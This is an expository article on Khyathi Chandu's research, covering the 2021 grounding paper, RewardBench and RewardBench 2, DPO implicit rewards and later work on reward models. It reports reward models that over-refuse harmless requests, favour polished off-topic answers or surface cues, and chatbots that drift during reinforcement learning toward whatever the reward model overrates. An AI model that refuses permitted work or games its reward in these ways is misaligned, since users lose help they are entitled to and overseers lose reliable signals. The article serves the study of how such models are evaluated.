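# Khyathi Chandu on evaluating reward models and vision-language models

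## Khyathi Chandu's career and the meaning of "grounding"

Khyathi Raghavi Chandu researches natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, and systems that combine language with images and sound. Many of Chandu's papers, most of them written by large teams, bear on how to tell whether a machine's answer is good. They include RewardBench, a test of the models that score answers during training, and *Certainly Uncertain*, on when a system that reads images should express uncertainty. In an earlier paper, Chandu and two colleagues examined what it takes for a person and a machine to be talking about the same thing.

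Chandu earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, advised by Alan W. Black, Eric Nyberg and Yonatan Bisk, on "grounded multimodal long-form generation", which roughly means writing long texts from images and other sources. A typical project of those years was a 2019 dataset of 16,441 recipes with 160,479 photographs, from which a model had to write the cooking steps. The ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, lists it under *Khyathi Chandu*. Chandu then joined the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Chandu's personal homepage still lists a post there in Mosaic, Yejin Choi's team, but the newest item on the page dates from December 2023.

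Later papers show that Chandu moved to the French company Mistral AI. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper on a reasoning model, lists Chandu as a core contributor. *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, presents two models that accept both speech and text and can handle recordings of up to 40 minutes. Chandu is eighth in its author list, which orders core contributors by first name. The most recent paper, *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that turns text into speech. It dates from March 2026 and again lists Chandu as a core contributor, so Chandu probably stayed at Mistral at least until that spring.

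In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, which gives each answer a number meant to track how much people would prefer it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text.

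The speech model gives a small example of why the scoring needs checking. The Mistral team had it produce several recordings for each prompt, then sorted them into winners and losers using word error rate (how often a transcription program gets the words wrong), likeness to the target voice, steadiness of volume, an automatic quality score called UTMOS and the judgments of language models. DPO on those pairs cut the error rate from 4.08% to 0.83% in German and from 5.01% to 3.22% in French, but the rate rose from 3.39% to 4.99% in Hindi. The team also found that UTMOS, which had helped to pick the winners, correlated only weakly with what listeners preferred. Of two rival models from the company ElevenLabs, the one that did better on most automatic measures did worse with human judges.

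### Two definitions

In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) start from the fact that NLP researchers and cognitive scientists use the word "grounding" differently. NLP researchers use it for any linking of text to data or to something other than text, such as a caption to a photograph or a question to a row in a database. Cognitive scientists, following work by Herbert Clark and others from the 1980s on, use it for the process by which two people establish the shared information they need to communicate. Under the NLP definition, a system has grounded the word "rack" once it has matched the word to an object, whereas cognitive scientists would say this happens once both parties know which rack they mean.

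Chandu and colleagues argue that the second definition "subsumes" the first and shows what NLP has left out. In their abstract, they write more cautiously that this definition "might implicitly capture the NLP usage but differs in intent and scope". How far the stronger claim holds depends on how they develop it.

The most important part is the contrast between static and dynamic grounding. In static grounding, a person queries an agent, which searches its data, retrieves something and replies. Their example is a request for the weather report. Nobody in the exchange doubts the weather database, so success depends only on linking the query's words to the right entry.

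In dynamic grounding, the person makes a request, the agent asks for clarification or acknowledges the request, and the person clarifies or confirms. They repeat this until they have common ground, and only then does the agent search, frame a reply and deliver it. Suppose someone asks a household robot to place the dragon fruit on the rack. A static agent links both nouns to objects and moves the fruit. A dynamic agent that doesn't know what a dragon fruit is asks, learns that it is the reddish-pink fruit on the bottom left, and remembers this for later. If there are several racks, it asks which one. The person can also answer by pointing or looking, which brings the object itself into the exchange as a third element. Developmental psychologists call this triadic joint attention.

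The difference matters for testing because a benchmark with one correct rack per question gives credit to an agent that guesses correctly and none to an agent that asks, even though asking is the habit Chandu and colleagues want to encourage.

### Stages and constraints

The paper also divides common ground by depth, into four stages it calls purviews. Localization is finding what the words refer to. To fetch a blue sweater, an agent has to understand "blue" and "sweater" separately and then find the thing that is both. At the stage of external knowledge, the agent checks the concept against other sources. In the running example, a user who has been asking about Robert Downey Jr.'s role as Tony Stark wants to know whether Stark is the head of SHIELD, and the answer differs between the films and the comics. At the common sense stage, the agent takes the situation into account. Someone who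 is cold and asks for a blue coat wants a warm one, not a formal one.

Chandu and colleagues note that common sense saves some of the effort of clarification, since an agent that infers the warm coat does not need to ask. They do not give a rule for when an agent should infer and when it should ask. This gap matters because a wrong guess may go unnoticed, while a needless question takes only a few seconds.

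The last stage, personalized consensus, covers the shorthand that two parties develop over many conversations. The paper accepts that what the pair treat as true "need not be the same as the ground truth", provided that they understand each other. This allowance is meant for harmless abbreviations, but the paper's own example shows that it can also let in factual errors. The agent knows that the user likes Disney films and is interested in Downey, so it recommends *Dolittle*, which the paper describes as a Disney movie, although Universal released it. The user might be delighted, and the conversation would count as a success, despite a false premise that a check at the earlier stage of external knowledge would have caught.

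The medium of a conversation also limits what the two sides can do to reach agreement. Chandu and colleagues adapt eight constraints from a 1991 chapter by Clark and Susan Brennan:

| Constraint | Meaning for a person and an agent |
|---|---|
| Copresence | They share the physical surroundings of the data |
| Visibility | One or both can see the data |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking |
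| Cotemporality | Each receives a message at about the time the other produces it |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order |
| Reviewability | The agent goes back over the common ground, since people forget |
| Revisability | Either side can return to an earlier utterance and correct it |

Clark and Brennan used the list to compare media. Face-to-face talk has the first six properties, while e-mail has only the last two, since a writer can rework a message before sending it and a reader can look at it again. Chandu and colleagues treat those last two more as things an agent does during a conversation. They found that researchers had worked steadily on visibility, audibility and cotemporality but had neglected simultaneity, sequentiality and revisability. Researchers had neglected sequentiality mostly in media where the order breaks down,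 such as long e-mail threads and comment sections, where many irrelevant messages can separate a reply from what it answers.

Revisability deserves the most attention of the three, because without it an early misunderstanding persists. In *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, published a few months earlier, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) treat the ability to make mistakes and recover from them together as key to grounding.

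Engineering has since made progress on simultaneity. *Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which lists Chandu among 14 core contributors, describes a model that transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking. For every 80 milliseconds of sound, it produces either a piece of text or a placeholder that means "wait". At a delay of 480 milliseconds, its average error rate on a test in 13 languages was 8.72%, close to the 8.23% of Whisper, a widely used model that needs the whole recording first. At a delay of 960 milliseconds, the rate fell to 7.70%. The model does not converse, so it supplies only the listening half of simultaneity, and an agent that interrupts to ask "which rack?" would need more.

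### The survey and its proposals

To see how their field used the word "grounding", Chandu and colleagues searched S2ORC, a large collection of research papers, for work from 1980 to 2020 that mentions it in the title or abstract. They annotated each paper on seven questions: whether it introduced a new task, whether it introduced a new dataset, whether it covered several languages, how much of the world it dealt with (text alone, sights and sounds, physical action, or social life), and which domain, task and technique it used.

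The text reports trends but doesn't give a total number of papers. New datasets had multiplied, especially for images, but there was no similar rise for conversation or for robots and other embodied agents. The most common technique was fusion, which combines the numerical representations of, say, an image and a sentence. Projecting both into a shared space came next, and aligning one with the other was less common. Research on sights and sounds dominated the decade. Work on physical action showed no such trend, and work on social interaction had picked up only in the last year. Studies in more than one language were "still incredibly rare".

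The search method suits the question of what people mean when they write "grounding", but it gives weaker evidence that few people studied grounding itself. It would miss a paper on clarification questions that doesn't use the word in its title or abstract, and Chandu and colleagues cite a fair amount of work on clarification. They acknowledge that their collection is not exhaustive. The skew toward images is probably real, but its size is hard to judge.

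They tend to propose reusing existing resources, since new datasets are expensive. For the four stages, they suggest "longitudinal benchmarking", which runs one dataset through a chain of tasks instead of following the usual practice of gathering many datasets for a single task. The chain goes from detecting objects in an image, to connecting them with a knowledge graph, to common-sense understanding, to empathetic dialogue, with each task's output feeding the next. This is meant to show where a model is weak, but a tester would also have to supply correct inputs at each step, because a model that misidentifies the object at the start will fail at every later task regardless of its common sense.

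To cover more languages, they recommend translating existing data, as other researchers had done by adding German and Japanese captions to English image collections. Chandu was later first author of LOWRECORP, a 2023 challenge that, according to the *Publications* page of Chandu's website, offered web software for collecting conversations about a document or an image directly in languages with little data. The same session also produces a summary of the conversation, which makes better use of the speakers' time.

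Chandu and colleagues want people in the loop for dynamic grounding. Among existing ways to use human feedback, their 2021 paper cites a 2020 study by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, an early case of RLHF that trained a model to write summaries. Chandu and colleagues accept that feedback can come as scores but argue for feedback in ordinary language, because it resembles the way people reach common ground. Such feedback can show what the user meant, not just that an answer fell short. They say the most urgent need is for ways to measure how common ground develops over a conversation, but they do not supply one.

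### Common ground and reference to the world

Philosophy offers the best test of the claim that the cognitive-science definition of grounding includes the NLP one. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the internal states of a language model, which are lists of numbers, could be about anything outside language. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to what it stands for in the world, as the word "Paris" connects to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to stored perceptions and movements, and relational grounding connects words to other words. In communicative grounding, speakers build common ground with each other. Epistemic grounding links expressions to a store of knowledge.

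They cite Chandu and colleagues twice, under communicative grounding for the static and dynamic distinction and again under epistemic grounding, so in their classification the 2021 paper covers two different relations. They hold that reference and common ground are distinct but related. Two speakers who have seen and learned different things may connect the same word to the world in different ways, and they need to work together to be sure they mean the same thing. That is a good argument for dynamic grounding, but it presupposes that each speaker's words connect to something before conversation aligns those connections.

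Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the separation with a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighboring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English learns the statistical patterns of the messages, cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways may never notice. The octopus could ask for clarification and confirm the reply, so every step in the dynamic loop would appear to succeed, yet intuitively its signals would mean nothing to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is misleading when applied to language models, but their argument relies on how the models came to be, not on how smoothly a conversation goes.

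The subsumption claim therefore holds in a limited sense. Whenever a system answers a person's query, one can describe the lookup as a conversation in which both sides take the data for granted, as static grounding does. But an account of common ground does not thereby explain how words connect to the world. An image classifier that labels a dog in a photograph links text to an image without any conversation. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees with them that only referential grounding connects words to the world.

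The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. It sets two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and training or evolution must have selected it because it carries that information. On this account, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so linking text to pictures, the most common kind of grounding in the 2021 survey, is not enough by itself. Writing about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that takes pixels as input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns among pixels.

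Their most straightforward argument for selection rests on fine-tuning, the further training that makes chatbots helpful and accurate; the 2023 version singles out RLHF. They argue that when training favors true answers, it preserves the internal states that carry information about how things are. If a reward model instead gives high scores to answers that merely please, RLHF will select for those answers, and the case for reference gets weaker.

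## How RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer

Before 2024, researchers had few tools for testing whether a reward model favors good answers over ones that merely please. Developers evaluated their finished chatbots in detail but mostly checked reward models against test data from earlier RLHF projects. In March 2024, AI2's launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), presented what the laboratory called the first benchmark for reward models. Nathan Lambert led the project, and Chandu is sixth of the paper's twelve authors. The final version, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

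The scores below come from the June 2024 revision, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than 80 models. They are now out of date, and the ranking was already changing quickly then. Starling-RM-34B led in March but was fifth among the open models by June. The method and the kinds of mistakes it exposed have lasted better.

### From preferences to a number

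To build a reward model, developers usually copy a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two rewards to a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for answers A and B, then

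P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If answer A gets a reward of 2 and answer B gets 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the chance depends only on the difference between the rewards. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

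Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimizes the loss

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31. It rises to 0.69 if the rewards are equal and to 1.31 if they are swapped, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order produce the largest corrections.

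DPO does without a separate reward model, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, showed that the language model it trains implies a reward of its own:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. The trained model gives the answer probability π(y|x), and a reference model, normally the same model before DPO, gives it probability π₀(y|x). The positive constant β controls how closely training keeps the model to its reference. Z(x) is a normalizing term that sums over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

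r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x))

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only that difference. Suppose DPO has made answer A twice as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The two logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so A wins, even if B is still more probable overall. With β at 0.1, the implied probability that A is preferred is only 53%. A different β would change that percentage but not which answer wins.

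The comparison depends on having the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues left the reference out and compared raw probabilities, all 14 DPO models in that experiment lost between 4.5 and 18.0 points of accuracy. Using a similar but wrong reference reduced accuracy to about chance. Some developers had not documented which reference they used, so a few DPO models may have scored badly for reasons that have little to do with their preferences. The Qwen1.5 chat models may be an example. Without a reference, three of them gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat but lost about as much on harder chat and on safety.

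### The test

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four sections, and each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. People on Lambert's team or in the projects that supplied the data checked the pairs by hand. The reward model scores each answer separately. Its accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which it scores the chosen answer higher, and random guessing would get 50%.

| Section | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
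|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or with a high grade | From a weaker model, or with a low grade |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often looks good but misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Declines harmful requests, helps with harmless ones | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a correct solution | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

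Earlier research had found that reward models tend to favor long answers, so the team tried to keep chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. For 95 chat prompts, they paired answers from two models whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters but differ widely in quality. More than ten reward models scored above 90% on this set, so they could recognize the better answer without relying on length.

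Within a section every prompt has the same weight, except that in Reasoning the team gave mathematics and code equal shares. The overall score also includes a fifth part, Prior Sets, which averages accuracy on four older collections of preference data with about 17,000 comparisons. It has half the weight of the other sections because the team considered the data noisy and the tasks poorly defined. The top model in June 2024 was ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its score works out as

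(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

with the sections in the order of the table and Prior Sets last.

Even at half weight, the older data could change the ranking. StableLM 2 12B Chat, a DPO model, averages 81.0 on the four main sections, while RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary reward model, averages 79.8. When Prior Sets are included, StableLM drops to 77.4 and RM-Mistral-7B leads with 79.3.

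The team also asked general chatbots to judge which answer was better. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, averaging 88.1 across the four sections other than Prior Sets. ArmoRM averages 90.8 on the same sections, although Gemini did better on Chat Hard.

### Polished answers and surface cues

The clearest failures came in the Chat Hard section. Starling-RM-34B picked the chosen answer in 91.0% of the section's "natural" pairs, which resemble ordinary chat. In another set, where the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, it picked the chosen answer in only 42 of 134 pairs (31.3%). Guessing would have got about 67 right, so the model was favoring the off-topic answers, not just overlooking the mismatch. The most likely explanation is a preference for polish, since Lambert and colleagues describe some of these rejected answers as superficially high in quality.

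However, a reward model can do well on these trick questions without careful reading if it tends to favor the less impressive answer, a habit that will make it fail ordinary questions. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has only half a billion parameters, got 75.4% of these pairs right, against 67.9% for ArmoRM. Yet it preferred the better answer in just 9 of the 100 pairs in one of the easy chat sets, which compares GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of a much weaker model.

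The reward models' accuracy on Reasoning ranged from about 35% to 97%. In many of the code pairs, the two answers differ by only one or two tokens (words or parts of words), so the bug is almost the only difference between them. One older model from the OpenAssistant project scored the correct answer higher in 100% of the Python pairs but only 0.6% of the C++ pairs, so it is unlikely to have been detecting the bugs.

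The mathematics pairs are weaker evidence. The chosen solutions are human reference answers, while a version of GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model might tell them apart by style alone. Another OpenAssistant model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on mathematics but only 49% to 68% on code, depending on the programming language. GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.3% on mathematics and at least 96% on code. The small model is unlikely to have been better at checking solutions. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning data may contain spurious cues.

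### Refusing too much and too little

A reward model that always favored refusals would look very safe on harmful requests. The Safety section therefore includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, taken from a dataset called XSTest. In one, a novelist wants help describing an assassination. The chosen answer gives writing advice and the rejected one declines. Three models illustrate the patterns that the team found:

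| Reward model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest: should refuse | XSTest: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 |

ArmoRM is balanced between refusing and answering. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat over-refuses, scoring the refusal higher in more than half of the cases where it should have favored an answer. UltraRM-13b over-complies, scoring the harmful answer higher in 82 of 100 dangerous requests. The paper's full results list its accuracy on those requests as 30.0% instead of 18.0%, which is still far below chance.

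Training data can explain part of such differences. Lambert and colleagues report that two versions of the chatbot Zephyr differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The version trained on data with the refusals filtered out scored 61.0 on Safety, and the other scored 74.3.

The section's average is less reliable than its parts. XSTest supplies 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer, but the published averages can be reproduced only by swapping those two counts, so the scoring apparently gave too much weight to refusals. With the correct counts, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which over-refuses, would fall from 76.3 to 71.2, and UltraRM-13b, which over-complies, would rise from 54.3 to 58.0. Qwen would still rank higher, but the gap would shrink from 22 points to 13.

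### DPO models and older preference data

On Prior Sets, the ordinary reward models among the top 20 scored between 71 and 75, while the DPO models scored between 48 and 56, close to chance. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some of these older sets at 60% to 70%, because annotators disagree. For example, if 65% of people prefer answer A and each label comes from one person, a reward model that always picks A matches only 65% of the labels, even though most people agree with its choice.

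The ceiling is approximate. The best scores were 75.7 on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 76.7 on OpenAI's summaries, possibly because some models had trained on data from the same annotators. The DPO models still scored well below the ceiling.

RewardBench does not show whether DPO itself was responsible, since the models also differed in size and training data. Later work suggests that DPO does have an effect. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with separately trained reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the implicit reward did consistently worse.

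Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the reason. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The separate reward models usually held up better when the team paraphrased the test answers or translated them into another language. DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. When the subject differed from the training data, as with mathematics and code, the implicit kind did about as well or better. RewardBench's results roughly fit this, since several DPO models that did badly on Prior Sets scored close to 90% on Reasoning.

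A model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so Razin and colleagues also reject the idea that DPO models do worse because they must learn both. They trained models to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the separate reward models, but the implicit reward models could not produce a single valid route. Under the formula for the implicit reward, a valid route's reward goes up if training raises its probability from one in a billion to two in a billion, even though the model will still almost never write it.

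### When one answer is really better

Lambert and colleagues assume that when people have verified that one answer is better, for factual or other clear reasons, a good reward model "will choose the correct one 100% of the time". This is reasonable for buggy code, because anyone can run the two programs to see which one works.

It works much less well for matters of taste. Chat Hard includes 37 pairs from MT Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, in which GPT-4 had graded one answer 7 or 8 out of 10 and the other 5 or 6. The team wrote in its notes that these pairs mostly differ in style, such as length, and that the checkers "did not editorialize what is right" as long as there was a reason for the ranking. A reward model that gets such a pair wrong may only disagree with GPT-4 about how long an answer should be. These pairs make up 8% of the section, so their effect on its score is limited.

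The chosen answer could also be wrong even after verification. In one example the paper prints from the Chat section, the user asks how often certain words occur in a paragraph about the Amazon. The word "Amazon" occurs seven times. The chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one. The chosen answer is closer, but an accurate reward model could reasonably score both very low. One example doesn't show how common such pairs are, and the team did discard others because both answers were wrong.

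Judging safety is more subjective than checking code, but it isn't purely a matter of taste. Few people would defend giving instructions for a dangerous act, but whether a chatbot should help with a fictional assassination depends on policy. The team followed the intentions of XSTest's creators in such cases. They also note that the test may be unfair to a model designed to be used with a separate safety filter.

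Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the rewards. Scoring the better answer 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 10 higher. RLHF uses the rewards themselves, so two reward models with identical accuracy could train a chatbot to behave differently. The team plotted the rewards and found that their distributions varied widely between models, but they did not know which distribution would be best for training.

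The largest gap, which Lambert and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had not established whether a reward model that scores well on RewardBench also produces a better chatbot through RLHF. In June 2024 they were still running their first experiments on this, using both RLHF and best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A year later, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *RewardBench 2*, which introduced the successor benchmark, that progress in evaluating reward models had not brought matching gains in the models' usefulness.

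## Whether benchmark scores and human votes identify better models

In June 2025, Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark for reward models. To test whether a high-scoring reward model is also a useful one, they used reward models of very different quality in practice. Chandu is not an author, but the benchmark's safety prompts draw on a dataset that Chandu helped create.

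### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are questions people asked chatbots. These come from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of such conversations, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores four answers and gets credit only if it scores the one correct answer highest, so random guessing would get 25%.

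The last column of the table gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average in the paper, 84.1.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain errors, often subtle ones | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
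| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should not | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | 81.2 |

The labels are more reliable in some domains than in others. A short program can check for the letter "u", and the team reviewed every math problem by hand. For factuality, they relied on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two disagreed. More than half of the factuality prompts use errors that a model inserted on request, which reward models detected more easily than the errors models make on their own.

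The Ties domain tests the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores, which accuracy does not measure. A chatbot asked to name a color of the rainbow has seven right answers. A reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose it gives red 5, green 4 and brown 3.9. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but red's lead over green is ten times green's lead over brown, so training on these scores would mostly teach a chatbot to say "red". According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and this can produce worse chatbots.

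Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, partly because they had to pick the right answer over three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that scores the right answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time would get 90% with one wrong answer, but only 73% with three if its mistakes are independent.

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark matched more closely for these models than for outside ones. The team saw this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that outside developers had fitted their models to the first version. The evidence is weak, because the 120 models started from a handful of base models and used two sets of preference data, so they would probably have behaved more alike anyway.

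### Contextual noncompliance

Sometimes a chatbot should not do what a user asks. It might refuse, correct the request or state a limit, which researchers call noncompliance. This noncompliance is contextual because the right response depends on what the user is asking for and why. The 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2 draw on CoCoNot, a dataset that Faeze Brahman and colleagues introduced in *The Art of Saying No* (2024). Chandu is the paper's ninth author. This account of CoCoNot relies on Malik and colleagues' description, not the original paper.

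CoCoNot has a grading guide for each category of request, which allows partial refusals where they make sense. Malik and colleagues left four of the categories out of RewardBench 2 because people disagree about what a chatbot should do: subjective matters, requests that need a medium the model can't handle, underspecified requests, and requests that treat the chatbot as human. Without underspecified requests, RewardBench 2 does not test whether a reward model gives a high score to a good clarifying question, such as the "which rack?" an agent would ask in Chandu's 2021 paper on grounding.

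A bigger limitation is that the safety prompts don't include harmless ones like those in the first RewardBench. Each prompt comes with one noncompliant answer, which is the right one, and three compliant answers, so a reward model that always favored refusals would get a perfect score. The top model's 96.7 is good evidence that it recognizes requests to turn down, but it may still favor refusals too often. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer labeled correct declines because of the risk of infection and scarring. Others might prefer an answer that explains how to do it safely.

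### Picking answers and training on rewards

For best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an AI2 chatbot that had not yet had preference training, answer questions from seven tests 16 times each. The tests covered areas including mathematics, code and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it rated highest for every question. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores of the answers they picked, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

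The high correlation is a strong result, but the conditions favored it. The team had tried stronger chatbots and found that so many of their 16 answers were right that it mattered little which one was chosen. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

Second, the team tested reward models in RLHF itself by training the same chatbot with 17 different ones, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version AI2 had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

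| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, low-scoring | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama-based | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Nine reward models from the chatbot's own family gave almost identical results, although their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. The best chatbot of all came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

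The three reward models with the highest scores started from a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They were the best at picking among 16 answers, yet training with them barely helped. The top scorer raised the chatbot's average by 0.4 points. In a comparison that nearly isolates the cause, using the same preference data and settings, a Llama-based reward model produced a chatbot that averaged 56.4, while two Tulu-based ones produced chatbots that averaged 59.5 and 60.3. Even a small mismatch can have this effect, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were built from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

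Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters so much, but they found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, which may contribute. The difference between the two tests is easier to explain. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model only ranks answers that the chatbot already writes. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers, so the chatbot can drift toward whatever the reward model overrates.

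They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF results. The Llama-based models are convincing evidence that it isn't sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because it comes from three low-scoring reward models, and the team had deliberately trained such models on reversed labels. A score of about 50 was also enough. Even the reward model that scored 42.0 produced a chatbot that averaged 56.4, the same average as the chatbot produced by the Llama-based reward model that scored 69.4.

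The first RewardBench and two rival benchmarks showed the same pattern. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97 across the 17 reward models, so the new version seems to add little to the old one for predicting RLHF results. The team recommends copying the recipe behind a top reward model and applying it to one's own chatbot, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

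### Later evidence from training

Lineage can't be the whole explanation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used models from one family, Qwen3, to judge pairs of stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before deciding, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size tested. But when the judges supplied preferences for training story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

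Writing quality was measured by another model, a large judge trained on Reddit votes. That model also gives only a verdict, so it may share the verdict-only judges' biases. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive, and the two kinds of judge being compared also differed in training. The result is a good reason to doubt the accuracy ranking, but not to prefer verdict-only judges in general.

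A reward model can also be accurate and still be of little use in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that did well on a fixed test but gave almost the same reward to all four answers in each group the team examined. The training method learns from differences in reward within a group, so it could learn little from this judge. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied its rewards more and trained the best model in the comparison. The team examined only eight groups per judge, but the explanation is plausible, and it leads them to recommend choosing a judge by the quality of the model it trains.

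A reward doesn't have to become less accurate as the model it trains changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the developers adjusted a reward on answers from four other models so that its probabilities matched how often the answers were right. They then froze it and used it to train a small Qwen3 model. Across 25,600 new answers per run, its probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for another judge. However, these questions had an answer key, which doesn't exist for short stories.

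### Reward-model testing in late 2026

Malik and colleagues published the RewardBench 2 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and models still seem to have room to improve on the benchmark. An undated Stanford University database lists 188 models tested on it and marks it as not saturated. Most of the room for improvement is in following precise instructions and in math, since the best models already score close to the maximum on Focus and Safety.

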